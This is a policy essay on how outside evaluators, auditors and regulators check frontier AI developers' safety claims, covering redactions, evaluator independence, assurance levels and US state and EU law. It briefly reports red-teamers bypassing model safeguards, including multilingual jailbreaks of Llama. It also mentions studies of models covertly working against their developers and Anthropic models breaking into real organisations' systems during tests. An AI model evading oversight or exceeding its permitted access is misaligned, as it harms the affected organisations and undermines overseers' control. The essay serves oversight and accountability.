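OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot that METR and Redwood finished in August did not follow this practice. The pilot may have been an exception, but the difference is a good reason to check the terms of each engagement instead of relying on a company's general description.

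The evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter in September, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

The two sides' stated positions were close. The companies accepted that evaluators should control their findings, and a company could redact a trade secret without changing a finding. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk, like the compute estimate that Anthropic withheld in 2025. If the company alone decides what counts as confidential, it can remove the evidence for a finding it dislikes.

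### The fear of leaks to rivals

The companies told evaluators they were worried that embedded staff could take what they learned to a competitor. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models of four competing companies, including those models' raw reasoning, so one careless or dishonest employee could do a lot of damage.

METR (2026) says it tries to prevent leaks by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and limiting who knows what. But in August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry that a future attack would.

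Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find the same trade-off for a company's own auditors, because more technical access gives better assurance but creates more security risk. They suggest secure rooms and limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. OpenAI used similar precautions in the pilot. Its staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' devices never left the building.

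*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. These precedents show that outsiders can examine secrets safely. They are less helpful as models for publishing a reviewer's findings, because a possible buyer publishes nothing and a security tester normally reports only to the client.

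Some precautions against leaks also weaken the review. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Staff may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is watching. An evaluator limited to one lab at a time can't compare it with others, and becomes more dependent on it.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep evaluators' computers on site and to remove specific technical facts from a report. But a competitor gains very little from reading that METR found an argument weak, so the risk is a poor reason for a company to require its approval of a reviewer's conclusions. It is usually also a poor reason to stop a reviewer from saying that something was redacted.

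### The agreements that followed

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier, which only METR had reached, adds access similar to an employee's.

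SecureBio is in the first tier for its review of Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic could refuse to let it publish the review. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises that outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish anything, including criticism of the company, except confidential information. If the policy required a review, this one would not seem to qualify. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom once the review is finished.

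METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the same three among the kinds of information Anthropic may remove from a report. The difference between denying METR access and redacting a report matters because METR can judge whether a redaction is important only if it has seen the removed material.

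Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. It compares the arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its independence, because a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't dismiss them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, their terms differ considerably.

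- **Apollo** will publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal.
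- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall well short of that pledge. The evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system and can speak only to certain staff, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. The agreements could meet the accord and still fall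 short of Altman's pledge, because the accord does not say how outside reviews should work.

Apollo accepted an unusual condition that it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The condition protects OpenAI from rumours, but it gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish some of the most useful evidence an embedded evaluator can collect.

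Employees may also be afraid to talk to reviewers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, so anyone reviewing OpenAI should say whether the interviews were private and whether any employees refused to take part.

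### Choosing and paying reviewers

Anthropic's policy has three criteria for choosing who reviews its risk reports. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing AI for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and know how such tests can mislead. They must have incentives to be candid. They must also have no conflicts of interest. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people and their managers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

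These criteria are sensible but leave a lot to interpretation. Anthropic's example of a reviewer with poor incentives is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would not fit that description, though it would have nearly as much reason to please them. The criteria also don't define what counts as a financial interest.

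Accenture shows why the definition matters. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Even if Accenture owns no part of Anthropic, it could lose money if Anthropic's reputation suffers. Accenture would not qualify under the evaluators' open letter, which says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

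METR is vulnerable in a different way because it depends on AI developers for access. It can't do most of its work if they withdraw that access, and it has acknowledged that its access to non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it does accept free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR raised in the six months to August, so it is unlikely to have made METR much more favorable to the companies.

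Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even a reviewer with no financial ties would have this problem if the developer could choose someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

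The Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval is a real check on Anthropic's choice of reviewers, but the reviews come late. Anthropic's executives approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewers receive it within a week of the executives' approval and then have 30 days to comment. Their review can influence later decisions, but usually not the one the report supports. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

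### Levels of assurance

Two audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. The last column of the table below is an interpretation of what a reader could justifiably believe at each level.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader could believe |
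|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The findings about that system are sound if the company's information is accurate and reasonably complete |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | The auditor has checked important claims for itself, but the company could still have misled it |
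| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | An honest mistake or gap in the company's account is unlikely to have changed the findings |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The findings hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to scrutinize the case for requiring more audits, but it hardly affects how useful the scale is.

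A high level means that an audit's findings are reliable, not that the model is safe. An AAL-4 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible. A famous auditor doesn't guarantee a high level either. The Hugging Face investigation fits AAL-1 better than AAL-2, because OpenAI defined the subject and assembled most of the evidence. METR's new access at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 audit if METR uses it to check the company's claims and examine how it makes decisions. Neither that access nor QinetiQ's appointment as an adviser is an audit in itself.

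Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. In the pilot inside OpenAI, the evaluators examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. They published their summary on 22 October.

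## What regulators can demand and what they should publish

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, whereas a law can force a developer to hand over its analysis. As of late 2026, though, the three American states with laws on frontier AI let developers keep most of the reasoning behind a safety conclusion to themselves. The European Union's regulator can see far more of that reasoning, but the European public may see no more than the public in California does.

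### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Most of its requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. In it, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

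SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, whereas DeepMind did not define severe harm. The law's definition is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

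California's law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer does not have to publish a full assessment or send it to the state. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

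A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction, justify it as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the original text for five years. But like Anthropic's voluntary criteria, this rule doesn't cover omissions. If a developer never includes an embarrassing test in its summary, the rule doesn't require it to disclose the omission or keep a record of it.

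SB 53 also gives no official a right to inspect the originals. California's attorney general would have to get them through general investigative powers or a lawsuit. The duty to keep them is still useful, because a developer can't lawfully destroy the evidence before anyone asks for it.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This makes an explicit claim slightly more trustworthy than a vague one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. A California Assembly committee called the bill "a very light-touch approach" in its analysis.

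Employees may be the state's best source of information about omissions, because someone who knows about a missing test can tell officials exactly what to ask for. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents when they tell the attorney general that they reasonably believe their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger.

Two other California bills from 2025 concerned outside checks. As introduced, SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. The legislative session ended in August 2026, and any bill that had not passed by then would have to be reintroduced. Neither proposal should count as a legal duty unless it appears among California's enacted laws.

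### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act was stronger than the final version. It gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols and required annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement includes neither provision and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

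The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text, closely follows California's on publication, redaction and confidential summaries. The main difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting duties. For example, it could require developers to report every dangerous-capability test they run. Developers might challenge a demand for unredacted material, since the law doesn't expressly mention such demands. A separate bill, which was in committee in May according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks.

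Illinois passed the third state law in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar except for Illinois's audits, which no other state requires. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027 but the annual audits don't start until January 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

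The audit covers compliance with the law, not the safety of the model, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. However, the auditor has to check every requirement in the same section of the act, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a natural reading, an auditor who finds that a safety conclusion has no reasonable basis should report it. It is uncertain how thoroughly auditors will look, because the act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" and few exist for frontier AI.

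The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send a redacted copy to the state. The act does not explicitly entitle officials to the full report, but it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, but an auditor could know that a redacted passage was essential to the developer's argument when the attorney general did not.

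### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health and security. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or in some other way. Most leading Western developers signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks for much of what is missing from the reports in earlier sections. A developer must send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describes the conditions under which this justification would stop holding. It must also include:

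- all relevant test results, with the methods of scoring and elicitation and any comparison with human scores
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the developer used none

A developer following the code would have to explain its thresholds better than OpenAI explained its threshold for the viral-shell test. It also couldn't withhold the explanation from the AI Office as a trade secret, because the office gets the full report unless national security law requires redactions.

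The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report with the justification. The public could therefore be using a model before the AI Office has seen the test results. The code does not require developers to get the AI Office's approval for a release.

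The code's requirements for public disclosure are much weaker. Developers promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards or security, and the code doesn't require them to mark what they removed. California has a better rule on marking removals.

The AI Act also gives the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, powers over developers that did not sign. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. If the Commission can't tell from documents whether a developer has complied, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For older models, enforcement begins in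 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The table compares the rules for large developers. The EU column combines the act with the code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
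| What the public gets | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What the government gets | Summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus anything the new office adds | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | The full model report |
| Outsiders entitled to unredacted text | None | None | The auditor | The AI Office |
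| Duty to explain redactions to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records the developer must keep | Unredacted text for 5 years | Unredacted text for 5 years | Unredacted text for 5 years, and the audit report until 5 years after the model's withdrawal | Documentation for at least 10 years |
| Government power to test the model | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

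The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to demand documents. The state laws may not last. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Checking the file

A regulator with strong powers should begin by obtaining everything that informed the developer's conclusion. This includes the unredacted public report, the internal risk assessment, the full test records, the outside reviewers' unedited reports and any written objections from staff.

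The regulator should also ask for a signed list of every relevant test the developer ran, including abandoned ones. It can then compare the list with the public report. A developer that leaves a test off the list has made a false statement to a public authority, which is much easier to punish than an omission from a summary.

A regulator can't repeat every test, so it has to choose a sample. It should start with the tests that the conclusion depends on, then add a few others at random so that the developer can't predict which ones it will skip. It should sample the transcripts within a test the same way, picking them itself from the complete set.

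The five samples that the code requires are enough to show what a test looks like, but not whether the developer graded it accurately. Suppose the developer wrongly marked a share f of the model's attempts as failures. The chance that n random transcripts include at least one of these mistakes is about:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of a test's transcripts contain a mistake, a random sample of five has only a 41% chance of including one, and the AI Office would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance. If 2% contain a mistake, it would need 149. The AI Office should therefore use its right to ask for more samples whenever a conclusion depends heavily on one test.

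Re-scoring transcripts takes fairly little effort, but it catches only grading mistakes. Rerunning the test with the developer's set-up can also catch a misconfigured test, like the one behind OpenAI's corrected health scores. Neither check corrects for weak elicitation, so the regulator's own experts should try to get the model to perform better. On Astra's viral-shell test, for example, they would learn more from trying to raise the score than from confirming it.

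Scores vary between runs, so before rerunning an evaluation, the regulator should decide how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result. Otherwise it may be tempted to explain away any difference it finds.

The regulator should then separately question the people who ran the tests and the managers who signed the report. It should ask what result would have stopped the release, when the developer chose the threshold and who disagreed. For Anthropic's staff survey, a regulator could have asked the five employees why they changed their answers, instead of relying on summaries as METR did.

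Before deciding whether to approve a release, the regulator should record what it saw and tested for each important claim, whether it accepts the claim, and which parts it took on the developer's word. If officials write this record after approving a release, they will find it easier to remember the reasons in favour than the reasons against.

The regulator can publish most of this record without revealing anything dangerous. Here is an example about an invented developer:

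> We examined Developer A's claim that Model B gives novices no significant help in making biological weapons. We read the unredacted report and the company's signed list of 14 relevant tests. The public report describes only nine. The other five gave similar results, and we have asked the company to publish them. The claim depends mainly on three tests. We re-scored 150 transcripts from each and found no errors that would change the result. We repeated one test with our own tools, which raised the model's score from 41% to 52%. The company's threshold is 60%. We think its reasons for that figure are plausible but poorly supported, and two of the six employees we interviewed had argued for a lower one. We accept the claim for the version released on 4 May, on condition that the company repeats the test if it gives the model new tools. We did not examine the model's safeguards or the security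 of its weights. We have omitted the names of pathogens and the details of our prompts.

An attacker would learn almost nothing from this statement, but outsiders would learn that the margin was narrower than the company had reported, that the threshold was open to dispute, and that nobody had checked the safeguards.

The AI Office has the legal power to carry out this whole procedure. An Illinois auditor could do much of it from 2028, but the state's act doesn't require anyone to repeat a test. Officials in California would need the developer's cooperation or a legal case, and New York's new office would probably need to write new rules first.

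### Nuclear reactors and medicines

Other regulators already publish their reasoning about products that involve secrets. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators examine new reactor designs before anyone builds them at a particular site, in a process called Generic Design Assessment. The company publishes its safety case without the commercially sensitive and security-related parts, and answers public comments. The regulators publish their assessments of each technical subject, their more serious concerns, and the company's plans for resolving those concerns.

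In December 2011 the regulators gave interim acceptance to the AP1000, a reactor designed by Westinghouse, and listed 51 issues that the company still had to resolve. They didn't give full acceptance until March 2017. Readers could see throughout that the approval was incomplete and why, although they couldn't see every drawing. AI regulators could easily do the same. Readers would have learned far more about OpenAI's monitoring system from a public list of open issues than they did from the summary of the METR and Redwood pilot.

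AI regulators would find it harder to copy the rest of the process. A nuclear assessment takes years and covers a design that the company has largely fixed, while AI developers may replace a model within months. Nuclear engineers also have established standards. Because nobody can operate a reactor in Britain without a licence, the company has a strong reason to answer questions. Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI. In a reactor's safety case, the company can explain how the cooling system works without describing the guards, but an AI developer's case may be mainly a description of its safeguards.

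The European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. These include each trial's protocol, statistical methods and results, so outside researchers can check whether the company measured what it had planned to measure. The published versions omit details that could identify patients. A company can propose to redact commercially confidential information, but the agency decides whether to allow it.

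In the first year of publication, the agency released about 1.3 million pages and accepted commercial redactions on about 0.01% of them. This shows how little a company may be able to justify redacting when somebody else decides, though it doesn't prove that AI companies exaggerate their need for secrecy. Under the American state laws, the developer decides first what to redact, and officials may never see the text they would need to challenge that decision.

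A medicine is also easier to report on than an AI model. It stays the same after the trial, and the trial follows methods that statisticians broadly agree on. A full record of biological tests on an AI model might help someone make a weapon, which the results of an antidepressant trial would not. An AI regulator should therefore control redactions as the agency does, but accept a larger share of them.

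### Governments' own unpublished tests

Governments also test AI models and withhold the results. In October 2024, NIST and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers tried to break the safeguards of several AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in languages such as Russian or Gujarati.

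NIST finished a report but never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected, more specifically, that the reason was resistance to work on diversity and inclusion. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment, and these anonymous accounts don't settle why it withheld the report.

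If a company had done this, an assessor would first object to how much was withheld. NIST may have had a good reason to hide some of the 139 methods, at least until the companies had fixed the problems, but that would not justify withholding the whole report. Participants also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use, and publishing that finding would have helped other testers without helping attackers. NIST gave the public no reason for withholding any of the report.

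Governments have shown that they can publish unwelcome results safely. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, both since renamed, published a joint report on their tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They disclosed that testers had routinely got around the safeguards they tested, without publishing instructions for doing so. They published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 the following month.

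The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both rely on developers' agreement to test unreleased models. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is a fairly good example of disclosure, because readers know how limited its time and access were and can judge how little weight to give the absence of a finding.

Officials who demand details of model testing from companies have no good reason to withhold the same details about their own tests. When a government institute tests a model, it should publish which version it tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether the developer received the findings before release. Without these details, a line in a system card saying that the institute tested the model is worth very little. The institute should also disclose that a full report exists,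 even if it has to keep the report secret.

### Too few experts, and too close to the companies

The most practical objection to giving regulators more to check is that they lack the staff. Few people can judge a frontier model's biological or cyber abilities, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. The European Medicines Agency had a milder version of this problem. It suspended most publication of clinical reports in late 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and, except for reports on Covid-19 medicines, did not resume until September 2023.

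Money can solve part of the problem. New York and Illinois both charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and Britain's nuclear regulator charges the companies it assesses. Governments can also hire outside experts for a single investigation, as the AI Act allows. Illinois leaves the work to private auditors, who have about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That is a short time for a profession without agreed standards, and the new audit firms will compete with regulators for the same people.

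A regulator with a small staff can still do useful work if it chooses its tasks carefully. Asking for a list of tests takes one letter, and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found many of its problems on a first reading. The danger is that an overstretched regulator will skim a whole report and approve it, which would give the public false confidence. Such a regulator should instead check a few important claims properly and state publicly that it did not check the rest.

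Regulators can also become too close to the companies. They learn about the technology from developers, may hope to work for them later, and can start to see a delayed release as their own failure. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* joins other civil society groups in warning that the last round of work on the EU code emphasised engagement with the model companies, which may have weakened the code. But the institute's detailed criticism concerns the transparency chapter. The safety chapter is still fairly strict, since it obliges companies to hand over unredacted reports and random transcripts.

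Regulators can't judge a model without talking to the people who built it, so keeping them at a distance would create its own problem. Private auditors aren't clearly better. A developer in Illinois that dislikes its auditor can hire another the next year, but it can't replace the AI Office. A regulator that charges every developer a compulsory share of its costs also has less reason to please any one of them than an auditor working under contract.

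Regulators can best guard against favoritism by publishing the reasons for their decisions, because outsiders can then notice if a regulator keeps accepting arguments it would have rejected from a less friendly company. They can also rotate the officials who deal with each developer and restrict them from joining one soon after they leave. None of this would have helped with the NIST report, where the reported pressure was political. A law could address such pressure by setting a deadline for the agency to publish at least a summary of each test or explain why it can't.

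## Deciding what to do when the reasoning stays hidden

Assessors often have to act on a conclusion without seeing all the reasoning behind it. Their decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be as well as on what they believe about the model. Doubts they could accept for a minor release can be too serious for a model that could cause mass harm.

### From belief to action

Let p be the chance that a model is over a dangerous threshold. Let H be the expected harm if it is over and the developer releases it with only ordinary safeguards, and C the cost of caution, such as a delay. If caution would prevent the harm, it is worth the cost when:

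p × H > C, or p > C / H

C / H is the break-even chance. In the earlier invented example, an unexplained reassurance lowered a reader's estimate of p from 20% to 2.6% if the test was good, 13.6% if it was poor, and 8.4% if the reader couldn't tell which. The table applies those figures to three invented releases.

| Release | Cost of caution | Harm if over the threshold | Break-even chance | Decision |
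|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | $5 million | $10 million | 50% | Accept, even if the test was poor |
| Capable model with limited reach | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% | Depends on the test |
| Model that could cause mass harm | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% | Be cautious, even if the test was good |

The missing details would change the decision only for the capable model with limited reach, so an assessor should press hardest for them in that case. For the model that could cause mass harm, a full description of one good test would not be enough. The developer would need more independent evidence or stronger safeguards.

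Nobody can estimate the harm from a catastrophe precisely, but large errors in the estimate often don't change the decision. The model in the last row would still warrant caution if the harm were $5 billion or $100 billion. Caution also rarely prevents all the harm. If it prevented only half, the break-even chance would double.

### Five responses

An assessor has options besides trusting the developer or rejecting the model. The table lists five responses, from most lenient to strictest.

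| Response | When it fits | Public | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text or a trusted reviewer supports every load-bearing claim, or a mistake would do little harm | Use the model normally | Give an unqualified opinion | Take no action |
| Accept for a limited use or time | The evidence covers some uses but not others, or will soon be out of date | Limit the model's tools and permissions | State which version and uses the opinion covers | Set conditions and an expiry date |
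| Require controlled access | A load-bearing claim depends on material with a good reason for secrecy | Ask who has seen it | Make access a condition of giving an opinion | Demand the material or appoint an expert |
| Treat the model as over the threshold | Nobody can rule out the dangerous ability, but adequate safeguards exist | Take the precautions suited to a dangerous model | Assess the safeguards for the higher level | Require those safeguards |
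| Refuse | Evidence contradicts a load-bearing claim, or the harm could be severe and neither the evidence nor the safeguards are adequate | Don't use the model | Decline to support the conclusion | Block or withdraw the model |

The regulator's column describes what a regulator with full powers could do. The European Union's AI Office has most of these powers, while American state officials would often have to persuade the developer or go to court. An auditor can't stop a release but can refuse to endorse it. Members of the public have the least power over the developer, though a hospital or bank that buys a model can still decide which of its systems the model may access.

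An assessor can combine responses, for example by accepting a model for three months while an outside expert reads the withheld analysis. Each condition needs a date or an event that ends it. Otherwise a temporary acceptance tends to become permanent because nobody returns to the question.

Refusing a model is a poor way to punish its developer for secrecy. The developer may have a good reason to withhold its reasoning, and an assessor who would refuse the model even with controlled access gives the developer no reason to arrange it. If the developer won't let any qualified person check a claim on which many lives depend, refusal is reasonable even without evidence that the claim is false.

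### Treating a model as over the threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had launched with that classification. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

Requiring stronger safeguards whenever a developer fails to rule out danger gives it a better reason to test its models. A weak test then costs the developer money, whereas it would save money if only proof of danger triggered the safeguards. The main disadvantage is that legitimate users, such as people who look for security flaws to fix them, may face unnecessary restrictions.

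A developer that classifies a model as High as a precaution no longer has to show that the model is below High, but it still has to show that the High safeguards work and that the model isn't Critical. OpenAI's critics also disputed which safeguards the High classification required. An assessor should therefore ask what the developer did differently because of the classification.

The precaution also loses much of its value if the developer later changes the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but an assessor should also apply the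 old wording, under which Anthropic would struggle to claim that its models fall below the threshold.

### Who has to prove what

In a traditional safety case, the developer must show that its product is safe, so missing reasoning counts against the developer. This rule suits AI because the developer controls most of the evidence. If outsiders had to prove danger, a developer could protect a release by not looking for problems.

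Ryan Greenblatt accepts that developers should bear this burden, but argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that they should publish risk reports rather than safety cases. His ideal report would describe incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and gaps in the evidence. It would include all the significant information available for estimating the risk, but wouldn't have to state a level of risk.

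Greenblatt expects companies to write poor safety cases. He also thinks writing them would damage researchers' judgment by getting them used to arguing that a model is safe, especially at a company that would proceed even without a good case.

Greenblatt takes the main objection seriously. The same sparse evidence can be described as "the company can't show that this is safe," which sounds like a reason to pause, or as "there is no compelling evidence of danger," which sounds like permission to continue. He replies that a badly argued safety case is unlikely to provoke strong action anyway.

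The cases so far give Greenblatt's predictions some support. The Nimrod inquiry found that people working on the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which is the habit he fears. Google DeepMind's scheming case had serious gaps. Anthropic's policy also fits his expectation that companies will carry on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can report that it considers the industry-wide risk unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

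Anthropic's own reactions also suggest that evidence of harm influenced the company more than a finding that its argument was weak. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic went on to release stronger models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after discovering that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR agreed that the risk in February was very low.

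But Anthropic's February report also shows what can go wrong without a strict burden of proof. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also switched off logging of suspicious traffic. The February report did not cover these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

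If Anthropic had needed to show that the filters covered every route to its models, someone would have had to list the routes and might have noticed this one. A careless safety case could also have left it out. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, which was luck as far as the February rating was concerned.

The two positions are compatible, because Greenblatt's argument is mostly about what companies should publish, while the burden of proof determines what happens if the evidence isn't good enough. A regulator can require a risk report, including any embarrassing incidents, and still restrict a model if the report doesn't establish that the model is safe. The stricter standard should apply where the break-even chance is low. For a minor update, requiring a proof of safety wouldn't be worth the effort.

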